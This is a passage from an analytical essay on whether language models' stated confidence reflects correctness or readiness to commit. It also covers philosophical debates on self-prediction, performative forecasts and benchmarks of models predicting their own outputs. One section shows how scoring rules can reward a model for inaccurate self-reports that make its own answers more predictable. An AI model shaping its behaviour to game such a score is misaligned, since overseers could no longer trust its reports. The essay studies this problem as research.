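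In another test, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more often, but it was far more cautious than instructed. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, it abstained about half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

The models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. The ratings seemed to contain information about what the models would do that had little to do with whether their answers were right.

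### Predicting commitment and predicting correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed up this result with a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. Nothing in this phase mentions abstaining. In the second, the model sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating, and chooses whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

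Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B took multiple-choice versions of two tests, SimpleQA (obscure facts) and MMLU-Pro (mostly science and mathematics), and answered without reasoning first. Four reasoning models took these tests and two harder ones, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted each outcome with a statistic called AUROC. Like the concordance index, it is the share of pairs ranked in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. For correctness, each pair is a right answer and a wrong one, and ties count as half. For abstention, each pair is an answer that the model committed to and one that it withheld. The difference between the two scores is the decision–truth gap:

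gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness).

For example, Gemma 4's ratings on SimpleQA scored 0.80 for abstention and only 0.53 for correctness, a gap of 0.26 before rounding. The non-reasoning models had these gaps:

| Model | SimpleQA, ratings | SimpleQA, token probabilities | MMLU-Pro, ratings | MMLU-Pro, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
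| Gemma 4 31B | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The ratings always predicted abstention better than correctness. Calibrated token probabilities usually predicted the two about equally well, although on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's token probabilities showed nearly as large a gap as its ratings. In the reasoning models, the ratings predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, and the median gap was 0.16.

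AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so these results do not mean that a rating of 70% corresponds to a 70% chance of committing. The chance of committing also depends on how the researcher offers the choice. Kumaran's standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o committed to 28% of its SimpleQA answers with this warning and 65% without it. The model had given its ratings beforehand, so they were the same in both cases and could not have matched both rates.

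### Whether a threshold explains the gap

A report that reflects only the chance of being right can also predict abstention better than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 50% for half of its answers and 90% for the other half, and it commits when its report is above 70% and abstains otherwise. The report predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness less well, because half of the answers at 50% are right and a tenth of those at 90% are wrong. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.74, so the gap is 0.26, equal to the largest gap in the table.

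Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two explanations. On the truth-only account, a rating is an estimate of correctness plus noise. On the commitment account, it also contains a component that reflects the model's readiness to commit and is unrelated to correctness. On both accounts, the model commits when its rating is high enough.

To decide between the two accounts, Kumaran uses calibrated token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right. A linear regression predicts each rating from the token probability, and the residual is the part of the rating that the token probability doesn't explain. Kumaran expects the residual to be noise that predicts neither abstention nor correctness if the truth-only account is right. If the commitment account is right, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. The results fit the commitment account.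 Across the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and test, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness.

However, the argument has a gap, because noise can also predict abstention. Suppose a model has a credence of 70% in every answer, random noise moves its ratings up or down, and it commits whenever the rating is above 70%. The residual is then pure noise, which predicts every choice perfectly but does not predict correctness. Kumaran takes this pattern as evidence for a commitment component, but here the truth-only account produces it.

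The experiment's design rules out the simplest version of this objection. The model did not see its rating when it chose, so a random slip in the rating could not have affected the choice. The non-reasoning models also used greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. Whatever the residual shares with the choice must therefore come from how the network processes the question and the answer.

But the shared factor could still be a mistaken estimate of correctness. If a model overestimates its knowledge of French art, it will rate its answers about French engravers too highly and commit to them readily. Its excess confidence will predict commitment but not correctness, even though it is still a belief about correctness. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. The residual test can't distinguish such an error from a separate readiness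 to commit.

In some cases, the residual predicted correctness worse than chance. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.41, so answers with lower residuals were right more often. Kumaran considers this strong evidence against the truth-only account, since additional evidence of truth should not be associated with wrong answers. But the subtraction alone can cause such reversals. If nearly all ratings are equal, subtracting a multiple of the token probability from each ranks the answers in the opposite order to their token probabilities.

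Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro show this clearly, because over 98% of them were 100. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness, and the residual had 0.22, close to the 0.20 that reversing the token probabilities' ranking would give. The ratings in words varied more, so the effect on them should be weaker, but it may explain some of the reversals. It can't explain the residual's success at predicting abstention, because it lowers that score too.

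Kumaran also trained a probe on Gemma 4's activations from just after it had answered, before it saw the offer to abstain. The probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. We should expect some difference on either account, because the same network produces the choice from nearly the same text, while correctness depends on facts about the world that the network may not have learned.

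The steering experiment provides better evidence that ratings and choices have a common cause. Kumaran computed the difference between Gemma 4's average activations on high-rated and low-rated answers. He then removed the part of this pattern that matched a similar pattern for token probabilities. Steering the model towards low ratings along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high ratings had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. The result comes from one model because the two patterns were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

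The experiments make a good case that something inside the network affects both the rating and the choice to commit, and that token probabilities capture only part of it. They leave open whether that factor is a readiness to commit or a fallible belief about correctness. A more direct test would change the cost of a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with credence p gains by committing when

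p > c/(1 + c).

The threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4, so a model with a credence of 70% should commit in the first case and abstain in the second. If researchers announced the value of c before asking for a rating, a rating that reports credence should stay at 70% in both cases, while one that reports readiness to commit should fall as c rises.

### Belief as a bundle of dispositions

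Philosophers disagree about whether believing an answer differs from being disposed to stand by it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to believe the ice is thin is to tend to do things such as tell people so, skate warily and warn other skaters. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a newer version of this view, in which someone believes a claim if their dispositions, including how they tend to act, reason and feel, are close enough to those typical of people who believe it. If belief consists of dispositions, then a report that indicates a model's dispositions also indicates its beliefs, and the two readings of 70% may be the same.

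Some evidence suggests that the relevant dispositions tend to change together in language models. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that, in one set of comparisons across five training runs, lower stated confidence came with more "I don't know" answers and a greater tendency to stop after being told of a mistake. In strong models, a single latent belief also predicted choices across many different prompts.

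Even so, standing by an answer is only one part of the bundle. A model that believes the engraver was born in Lyon should also answer that the engraver was born in France and that a French parish probably has the baptism record. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tests for such connections by checking whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it. A model trained never to back down could keep answering "Lyon" under any pressure without drawing any of these conclusions. On Schwitzgebel's account, someone who has only part of the bundle neither clearly believes the claim nor clearly fails to. The answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated but withheld might be an example.

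Credence and commitment also respond differently to the penalty for a mistake. A dispositional theorist can identify a credence of 70% with a pattern of committing whenever the threshold is below 70% and abstaining whenever it is above, whereas commitment is the choice at a single threshold. Two models with credences of 60% and 95% would both commit when a mistake loses 1 point, but only the second would commit when it loses 4. Knowing that a model would keep Lyon on one occasion therefore reveals little about how strongly it believes Lyon is right.

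The two kinds of report are also checked against different facts. Suppose the Lyon model reports 90%, and a parish register then shows that the engraver was born in Geneva. The report is exactly right as a forecast of how often the model keeps Lyon when it can abstain, but as a probability that Lyon is correct, it has a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

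## Predicting an answer while deciding it

A model that predicts its own next answer also produces that answer, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over the rain. Long before language models, philosophers argued about whether people can have a credence about a choice they are still making. For example, someone choosing a wine might think there is a 70% chance that they will order the red. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that such a probability doesn't exist, or at least has no use, until the decision is over. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". If their view applies to language models, a 70% probability for an answer that the model is still working out can't be a self-prediction credence.

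### The case against predicting one's own choice

Spohn's argument, from the 1970s, relies on the betting account of credence. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A credence in an event is a betting rate, which is the fair price of a ticket on the event divided by the ticket's prize.
2. Whether a bet on one's own act is attractive depends only on the net gain, which is the prize minus the price.
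3. The net gain can change while the ratio of price to prize stays the same, so there is no betting rate for the act.
4. Therefore there is no credence in the act either.

Figures from Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* illustrate the second premise. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by the equivalent of €4. A ticket that costs €10 and pays €15 if the diner orders red nets €5, more than the €4 preference, so the diner should buy it and order red. A ticket that costs €4 and pays €6 nets only €2, so the diner should refuse it. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so a stranger with no influence over the order would treat the two tickets alike.

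Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument:

1. While people deliberate, they must regard each of their options as something they might do.
2. Suppose a diner who prefers red has a probability of ordering it, and this probability sets the price the diner would pay for a bet on red.
3. The diner can guarantee a win by taking the bet and ordering red, so any price up to the full prize is acceptable. The betting rate is therefore 100%.
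4. The diner is then certain to order red, so by the first premise white is no longer an option.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so people's only options are the ones that rationality permits, and the principles of rational choice never rule anything out.
6. Those principles should sometimes rule something out, so we must reject the supposition in step 2.

Levi accepts that people could have probabilities for their options without contradicting themselves. But they couldn't use these probabilities to calculate an option's expected value, which Levi considers the purpose of having them. Spohn also argues that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is.

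### Replies from Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's second premise requires the diner to be certain of ordering red after betting on it. Buying the ticket and ordering the wine are separate acts, and a diner who doubts that they will order red after buying the ticket has to consider its price as well as the net gain.

In Rabinowicz's repaired version of the argument, offering the bet gives the diner a new reason to order red, which raises the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this version but concludes only that betting rates can't measure such probabilities. In a similar example, Hájek is confident of falling asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would make sleep much less likely. The original confidence was real, even though this bet couldn't have measured it.

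In theory, some bets avoid the problem. Rabinowicz imagines people agreeing on a price for a ticket before they learn whether they must buy or sell it. If P is the diner's credence in ordering red, C the price and S the prize, buying has an expected gain of PS − C and selling has an expected gain of C − PS. A diner who wants neither gain to be negative will agree only if C/S = P. Because the diner doesn't know which side of the bet they will be on, the agreement gives them no extra reason to order either wine. Rabinowicz concedes that people are rarely so uncertain about which side they will get.

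There is also an objection to Levi's third step. Rabinowicz compares the diner to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Likewise, the diner's willingness to bet on red *and* order it doesn't show a willingness to take the bet alone. Levi replies that a person who is deliberating controls both acts, so there is no room for doubt, and that a person who has doubts is no longer deliberating.

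Hájek's better objection is that rational people needn't be certain of their own rationality. Even if they are certain that they will choose rationally, they may still have to work out which choice is rational. If they already knew, they would have little reason to deliberate. Hájek also points out that Spohn and Levi's view conflicts with the Principal Principle. If the diner learns while deciding that there is a 60% chance of ordering red, the principle requires a credence of 60%, but the view doesn't allow that credence.

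In response to the claim that such probabilities are useless, Rabinowicz suggests that people can save time by giving less thought to options they are unlikely to choose. Hájek cites a theory by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which people deliberate by repeatedly revising the probabilities of their options.

In *Levi on causal decision theory*, Joyce (2002) argues that to act deliberately, people need beliefs about their own decisions. These beliefs become true because they help cause the act they predict. Joyce agrees with Levi that they don't *justify* the act, since "I will probably order red, so I should" is bad reasoning.

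These replies show that the betting arguments don't rule out a credence about one's own choice, but not that a person who is deciding would find it natural to consult one.

### Transparency

Liu and Price argue in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that much of this dispute is about words. They compare a person making a decision to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are turning. The board might keep a record of the time it displayed before, but nobody should rely on that time while the board is updating. Similarly, people who are deliberating may retain an earlier probability that they will order red. Whether or not we call this a credence, it no longer guides what they do.

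In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price add the example of a phone that predicts its owner's choices. The owner and the phone together always have a probability for the owner's next act, even if the owner alone does not. Whether the agent has such a probability therefore depends on whether the phone counts as part of the agent. The same question arises for a language model if a probe predicts its answer from its activations.

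Liu and Price think the view has a true core, which they explain through what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you treat this as a question about the weather and look out of the window instead of examining your own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran extended this idea to action. When people are asked what they are going to do, they normally consider what they have reason to do, and they learn the answer by deciding.

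For example, a guesthouse owner might ask a guest, "Will you have toast today, and do you expect to order toast tomorrow?" The guest answers the first part by deciding and the second by forecasting. If the second part were instead "do you expect to order toast today?", it would seem only to repeat the first.

Suppose someone who wants to answer truthfully is asked, "How likely are you to say Lyon?" By transparency, they will consider whether Lyon is right. If they must give a percentage before deciding, the only number they can get this way is how strongly the evidence supports Lyon. That is a correctness credence, but they were asked for a self-prediction credence. If the Lyon model did the same and found the evidence evenly balanced, it would report 50%, even though it says Lyon in 60% of runs.

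The probability that an answer is correct and the probability that the model will give it can be much further apart. A model that has learned never to reveal where private individuals were born might assign a 95% probability to someone having been born in Lyon and still have almost no chance of saying so. If it considered only whether Lyon is correct, it would report 95% as its probability of answering Lyon. The probability it reports also depends on when it stops deliberating, because once it has settled on Lyon as its answer, it can report that it is nearly certain to say so.

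Transparency is a thesis about agents who take responsibility for their decisions, and it may not describe how language models work. But models could learn to make the same substitution from their training text, because when people in that text ask how likely an answer is, they nearly always mean how likely it is to be true.

A model's answer also depends partly on a random draw, which involves no deliberation. Liu and Price imagine a creature that moves left or right depending on an internal coin toss. While the coin is in the air, the creature can have 50% credence that it will move left. Similarly, a model at temperature 1 could finish weighing the evidence and still have a sensible credence about which city the program will draw.

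In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova shows how a forecast can matter to someone who is deciding without settling the decision. One would-be marathon runner has kept 30% of past exercise resolutions. Another trains reliably but has a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat the 30% like lottery odds, because whether they keep training is up to them. They can still use the figure to plan, perhaps by finding people to train with. A user who wants to know how often a model answers "Lyon" is in the same position as the bookmaker and needs the model's track record, not its resolution.

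### When the report can change the answer

Levi allows that people can predict choices they will make at other times, the way they predict other people's choices. It therefore matters whether a model makes its report in the same conversation as its answer or in a different one.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes prompts in which a model reports on its answer separately from giving it. In one, the model has to predict the first, second or third word of the answer it would normally give at temperature 0. In another, it has to predict, without solving an ethical dilemma, the probabilities its "future self" would give after reasoning step by step. If the model then answers in a new conversation, the prediction is not part of the input and can't affect the answer. The Lyon model's answer frequency is 60% whatever it predicted, so its report is an ordinary forecast. However, training a model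 on such forecasts can change the behaviour it predicts, as *Strangers to Themselves* found.

In the other set-up, a user asks, "How likely are you to say Lyon?", the model writes "70%", and the user then asks for the birthplace. The 70% is now part of the input and can change the answer frequency. The model might say Lyon more often, for example, because that fits the figure it has just given. Let g(p) be the frequency with which it says Lyon after reporting p. The report is accurate only if

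p = g(p).

A value of p that solves this equation is called a fixed point. (If the model gives its answer first, a later report can't change that answer, but it can affect subsequent ones.)

Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, because a published forecast can change what people buy or sell. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Grunberg and Modigliani with distinguishing private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. A model's report about its answer is a private prediction if it is made in another conversation and a public one if it is made in the same conversation.

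Three invented models respond to their own reports in different ways:

| Report that the model will say Lyon | Model A: g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | Model B: does what it called likelier | Model C: does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

A report of exactly 50% gives both answers the same probability, so the table is based on the assumption that models B and C treat it as a prediction of Lyon.

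Model A's only accurate report is 50%, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.6p. Suppose that, like the original Lyon model, it answers Lyon in 60% of runs when its input contains no report. A forecast of 60% made in another conversation would then be accurate, but putting that forecast in the model's input would lower the frequency of Lyon to 56%.

Model B could accurately report either 0% or 100%, because its report decides its answer. Studying the answers it gives after each report can't show which report is right, since each is accurate if the model makes it. Joyce gives a similar account of beliefs that make themselves true.

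Model C has no accurate report. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a person like this called Bob. If Bob sees a prediction that he will do something with a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. A machine can predict Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Once he sees them, even complete information about Bob wouldn't help, because every prediction leads him to do the opposite. (If he tossed a fair coin whenever the prediction was exactly 50%, that prediction would be accurate.)

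The more steeply g rises, the more a report acts as a decision. If g is flat, the report doesn't affect the answer and is purely a forecast. If g(p) = p, the model says Lyon with whatever probability it reports, so every report is accurate. Spohn and Levi's arguments concern people who have this kind of control over what they do. Model A is in between, since raising its report by 10 points raises how often it says Lyon by 6 points.

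### Continuity and greedy decoding

An accurate report always exists if g is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. Grunberg, Modigliani and the social scientist Herbert Simon were the first to prove this kind of result. If a report of 0% is inaccurate, the true frequency is above 0%, so the graph of g starts above the diagonal line on which frequency equals report. If a report of 100% is inaccurate, the graph ends below that line. Because the graph has no jumps, it must cross the line somewhere in between, and the report at that point is accurate.

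There can be more than one accurate report even when g is continuous. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Readers react to the forecast, and in this example a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. There is exactly one accurate report if g is continuous and its slope stays between −1 and 1 by some fixed margin, as model A's does.

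A language model usually reports one of 101 whole percentages, so continuity can only be approximate, and the exact solution may lie between two of them. If changing the report by one point never changes the frequency by more than one point, some whole percentage will be accurate to within a point. But the change in frequency could be larger, because the network processes "50" and "51" as different tokens and could respond to them quite differently.

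Greedy decoding produces jumps even when the network responds gradually. Suppose Lyon and Geneva are the only possible answers and each is a single token. At temperature 1, model A's probability of saying Lyon rises smoothly from 20% to 80% as the report goes from 0% to 100%. Under greedy decoding, it always says Geneva when the report is below 50% and Lyon when it is above. At exactly 50% the two tokens are tied, so the answer depends on how the program breaks ties. Greedy decoding therefore makes model A behave like model B. Reports of 0% and 100% are now accurate, and a report of 50% no longer is if ties always go to the same city.

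Greedy decoding can make a model that tends to contradict its own reports lose its only accurate report. If g(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p at temperature 1, that report is 50%. Greedy decoding turns this model into model C, which has no accurate report (again, if ties always go to the same city).

Lowering the temperature without reaching 0 makes the graph steeper but keeps it continuous. For model A, the slope at a report of 50% is 0.6/T. At T = 0.5 the slope is 1.2, and there are three accurate reports, at about 13%, 50% and 87%. The same network has one accurate report at T = 1 and two under greedy decoding.

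### Scores that reward inaccurate reports

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward accurate reports, assuming the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

Model A shows what can go wrong without it. The expected Brier score of a report p is g(p)(1 − g(p)) + (p − g(p))², and lower scores are better:

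| Report | Frequency of Lyon | Error of the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points too low | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 10 points too low | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 10 points too high | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 points too high | 0.20 |

For model A, the only accurate report, 50%, has the worst score. The formula simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%. A report of 100% adds 0.04 to the score for being inaccurate, but it also makes the answer more predictable, which lowers the other part of the score from 0.25 to 0.16. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind, in which predictions satisfy a strong form of calibration and still have the worst possible expected loss.

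An inaccurate report scores better here because the report strongly influences the answer. If the accurate report is 50% and g is a straight line, the accurate report has the best expected score when the slope is below 0.5 and the worst when it is above. When the accurate report is not 50%, an inaccurate one can score better even if the influence is small. For example, if g(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the accurate report is 70%, but the best expected score comes from reporting about 77%, after which the model says Lyon in 71% of runs. The score improves only from 0.210 to 0.207, but training to minimise it would still push the report towards 77%.

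Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule, some g has only one accurate report, and that report doesn't get the best score. If g is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no accurate report strictly between 0% and 100% gets the best score. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on the same research, calculates how large the errors can be when g is a straight line. With a slope of 0.25, the report with the best score can be off by up to 12.5 percentage points under the Brier score and about 5 under a logarithmic score. These results describe idealised forecasters who know g and choose their reports to get the best score. How closely a trained language model would resemble them is an open question.

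When several reports would be accurate, some also score better than others. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60% (lower is better). A forecaster who cared only about the score would prefer a near-certain bank run to an uncertain one.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For an event with two outcomes, such as saying Lyon or not, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to accuracy as desired, if the slope of g has a known bound. But these rules penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical for training. With three or more outcomes, such as Lyon, Geneva and Turin, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to accuracy as desired.

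Another remedy is to change how the forecaster learns. A developer could measure how often the model says Lyon after its current report, set the report to that frequency, and repeat. For model A, a report of 70% would become 62%, then 57%, then 54%, gradually approaching 50%. Each step treats the last measured frequency as fixed, so the model gains nothing by making its answer more predictable. For model C, the report would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

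A third approach, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to make several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. No forecaster then gains an advantage over the others by making the event easier to predict. The paper also describes an earlier result about conditional predictions, which state what would happen after each possible action. Forecasters have an incentive to make these accurate if the decision maker chooses at random and gives every action some chance. A researcher could ask model A how often it would say Lyon after each possible report, then insert a randomly chosen report into a new conversation and score the matching prediction.

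The simplest solution for a language model is to delete the report from the conversation before the model answers, which isn't possible with a forecast the public has read. The Brier score then rewards accuracy again, and model A's best report is 60%. But this figure is accurate only for conversations that don't contain the report. If a chat program leaves "60%" in the conversation and the user then asks for the birthplace, the model says Lyon in 56% of runs.

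## Whether models know how often they give an answer

If the Lyon model is asked in a separate conversation how often it names Lyon, the only accurate answer is 60%. Researchers test whether real models can answer such questions accurately by asking for a description of their answers or a rate, then running the original question several times in new conversations and comparing. Models have mostly done poorly so far, and even an accurate figure would not show how the model arrived at it.

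### Summaries compared with fifty samples

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can put their whole range of answers into words. For the Lyon model, a good summary would be "probably Lyon, possibly Geneva, and less likely Turin". To score a summary, one has to compare a sentence with a collection of answers, so they devised a fill-in-the-blank test called SelfReflect:

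1. Run the model 50 times on a question and keep the answers.
2. Run it again and hide one word of the new answer, as in "The engraver was born in ___".
3. Show a second model, the judge, the question and the 50 answers, and record the probabilities it gives to candidates for the missing word.
4. Repeat step 3 with the summary in place of the 50 answers.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and average it over words, answers and questions.

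If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the judge should fill the blank the same way both times. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens for every word only if the summary is as useful as the 50 answers for predicting another answer.

In the Lyon case, an ideal judge that had seen many answers would give Lyon 60%, Geneva 30% and Turin 10%. After a summary that mentioned only Lyon, it would give Lyon 100%. If all different words count as equally far apart, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.4 here. A summary with the figures 70%, 20% and 10% would score 0.1. (This half-sum is also known as the total variation distance. It ranges from 0 to 1.)

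The metric passed several checks. It scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities in 94.2% of cases, whereas a judge model that simply rated the summaries did so in 47.9%. The metric was less sensitive to relative likelihoods, and scored "most likely A, but could also be B" higher than "A or B" in 74.4% of cases.

The researchers then asked 16 models to summarise their own possible answers to factual questions, either directly or after reasoning about the options. For comparison, they also scored the model's greedy answer on its own, as if it were a summary, and a summary that the model wrote after seeing 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. These are the scores of four of the larger models, in thousandths, where lower is better:

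| Model | Questions with the same answer every time | Greedy answer alone | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 36% | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 120 | 96 |

Summaries written after reasoning scored worse than the bare greedy answer in 13 of the 16 models. Four models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did no better. Summaries of 20 samples beat the greedy answer in every model except the smallest, where the two tied.

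The unaided summaries did so badly partly because, when a model gives the same answer in every run, that answer alone is the perfect summary, and adding any alternative makes the score worse. For 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's samples all agreed but its summary mentioned several options. The greedy answer names only one option, so it is incomplete when the samples vary, as they did for 46% of questions.

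Sampling first helps because the model can then use the samples to estimate how often it gives an answer, without any knowledge of its own tendencies. If 12 of 20 sampled answers name Lyon, it only has to count them. The models did this about as well as people who summarised the same kind of samples.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the prompt asked for the possible answers to the question, which a model could reasonably take to mean answers that might be *true*. If a model always says Lyon but has a credence of only 60% in it, "probably Lyon, but perhaps Geneva" is an honest description of its belief, yet SelfReflect penalises it. On one set of questions, the summaries written after reasoning included the true answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the greedy answer, though longer lists include the true answer more often in any case.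 Kirchhof and colleagues treat the spread of a model's answers as its subjective uncertainty, so their test can't distinguish a model that doesn't know its answer frequencies from one that is reporting its beliefs.

### The rate of a feature in the model's own output

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) explicitly asked for a frequency. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a Python function that measures how deeply parentheses are nested. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it for the probability that its code would call any function from a list that included max(), if it wrote the code "multiple times with resampling". The model answered 0.92, but it called such a function in only one of five runs. The other four programs tracked the maximum with an ordinary comparison.

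One success in five runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true rate, so the model might call such a function half the time. But the interval excludes 92%. If that were the true rate, only about one in 5,200 batches of five runs would contain at most one success. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

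The benchmark scores a reported rate r against the observed rate f as 1 − (r − f)², which is 1 − 0.72² = 0.48 in this example. Because five runs are so few, even a perfect report loses points. If the true rate is p, the expected loss is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)/5,

and the second term is 0.05 when p is 50%, whatever the model reports.

A high raw score can also be easy to get. If a certain edit to a prompt changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that makes the same prediction every time, such as the model's average rate, and call the difference the skill score. The subtraction also removes nearly all of the noise from having only five runs, since that noise lowers both scores by the same amount.

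The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over nine kinds of question. This average can't exceed about 0.54, though Zeng and colleagues compare it with a ceiling of 1. When the question asks for a rate, guessing the average loses at most 0.25, because rates between 0 and 1 can't have a larger variance, so a perfect report can improve on that guess by at most 0.25. The same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5 for yes-or-no questions and about 0.67 for choices among three options. The best model achieved a little over a quarter of the 0.54 limit, which is still a weak result.

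Strong models also failed to predict their own answers in simple cases. In one test, a short misleading statement added to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve such predictions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded how each model behaved on about 100 datasets that the benchmark doesn't use, and rewarded it for predicting that behaviour. Training on all kinds of question together raised the average skill of all three models. The method also worked on Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Training on one kind of question often improved predictions on the others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce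 the correct reports, did not generalise reliably.

Such training could change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. To check whether this mattered, the researchers periodically remeasured the behaviour during training and updated the correct answers. Updating them made no significant difference, so the original measurements were good enough here.

### Stating a coin's bias and flipping the coin

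In another group of experiments, researchers ask a model to give an answer with a stated probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At temperature 1, it chose A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they swapped the two probabilities in the instruction, it chose B instead of A, so the stated probabilities did affect its choice, but it picked the more likely option every time.

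The decoding settings available to users can't repair this. On some of the tasks, the top token's logit was more than 14 above the next one's. To turn a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split, the temperature T would have to satisfy

exp(14/T) = 70/30, or T = 14 / ln(70/30) ≈ 17,

and OpenAI's service allowed a maximum of 2. Better prompts hardly helped either. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one draw at a time, and the average total variation distance from the target never fell below 0.43. When the model described the distribution, the distance was 0.03.

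The gap grows with training after pretraining. For OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage, the average gap was 0.24 after pretraining and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three further stages. The first of these was ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that rewards for correct answers are only part of the cause.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, examined token probabilities directly. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it for a flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. For five common families of distributions, the same model could state the family and parameters correctly in at least 90% of cases. Larger untrained models sampled no better.

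They then trained the small model with a reward that depends on how often each outcome has come up. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and an answer x earns

2(q(x) − f(x)),

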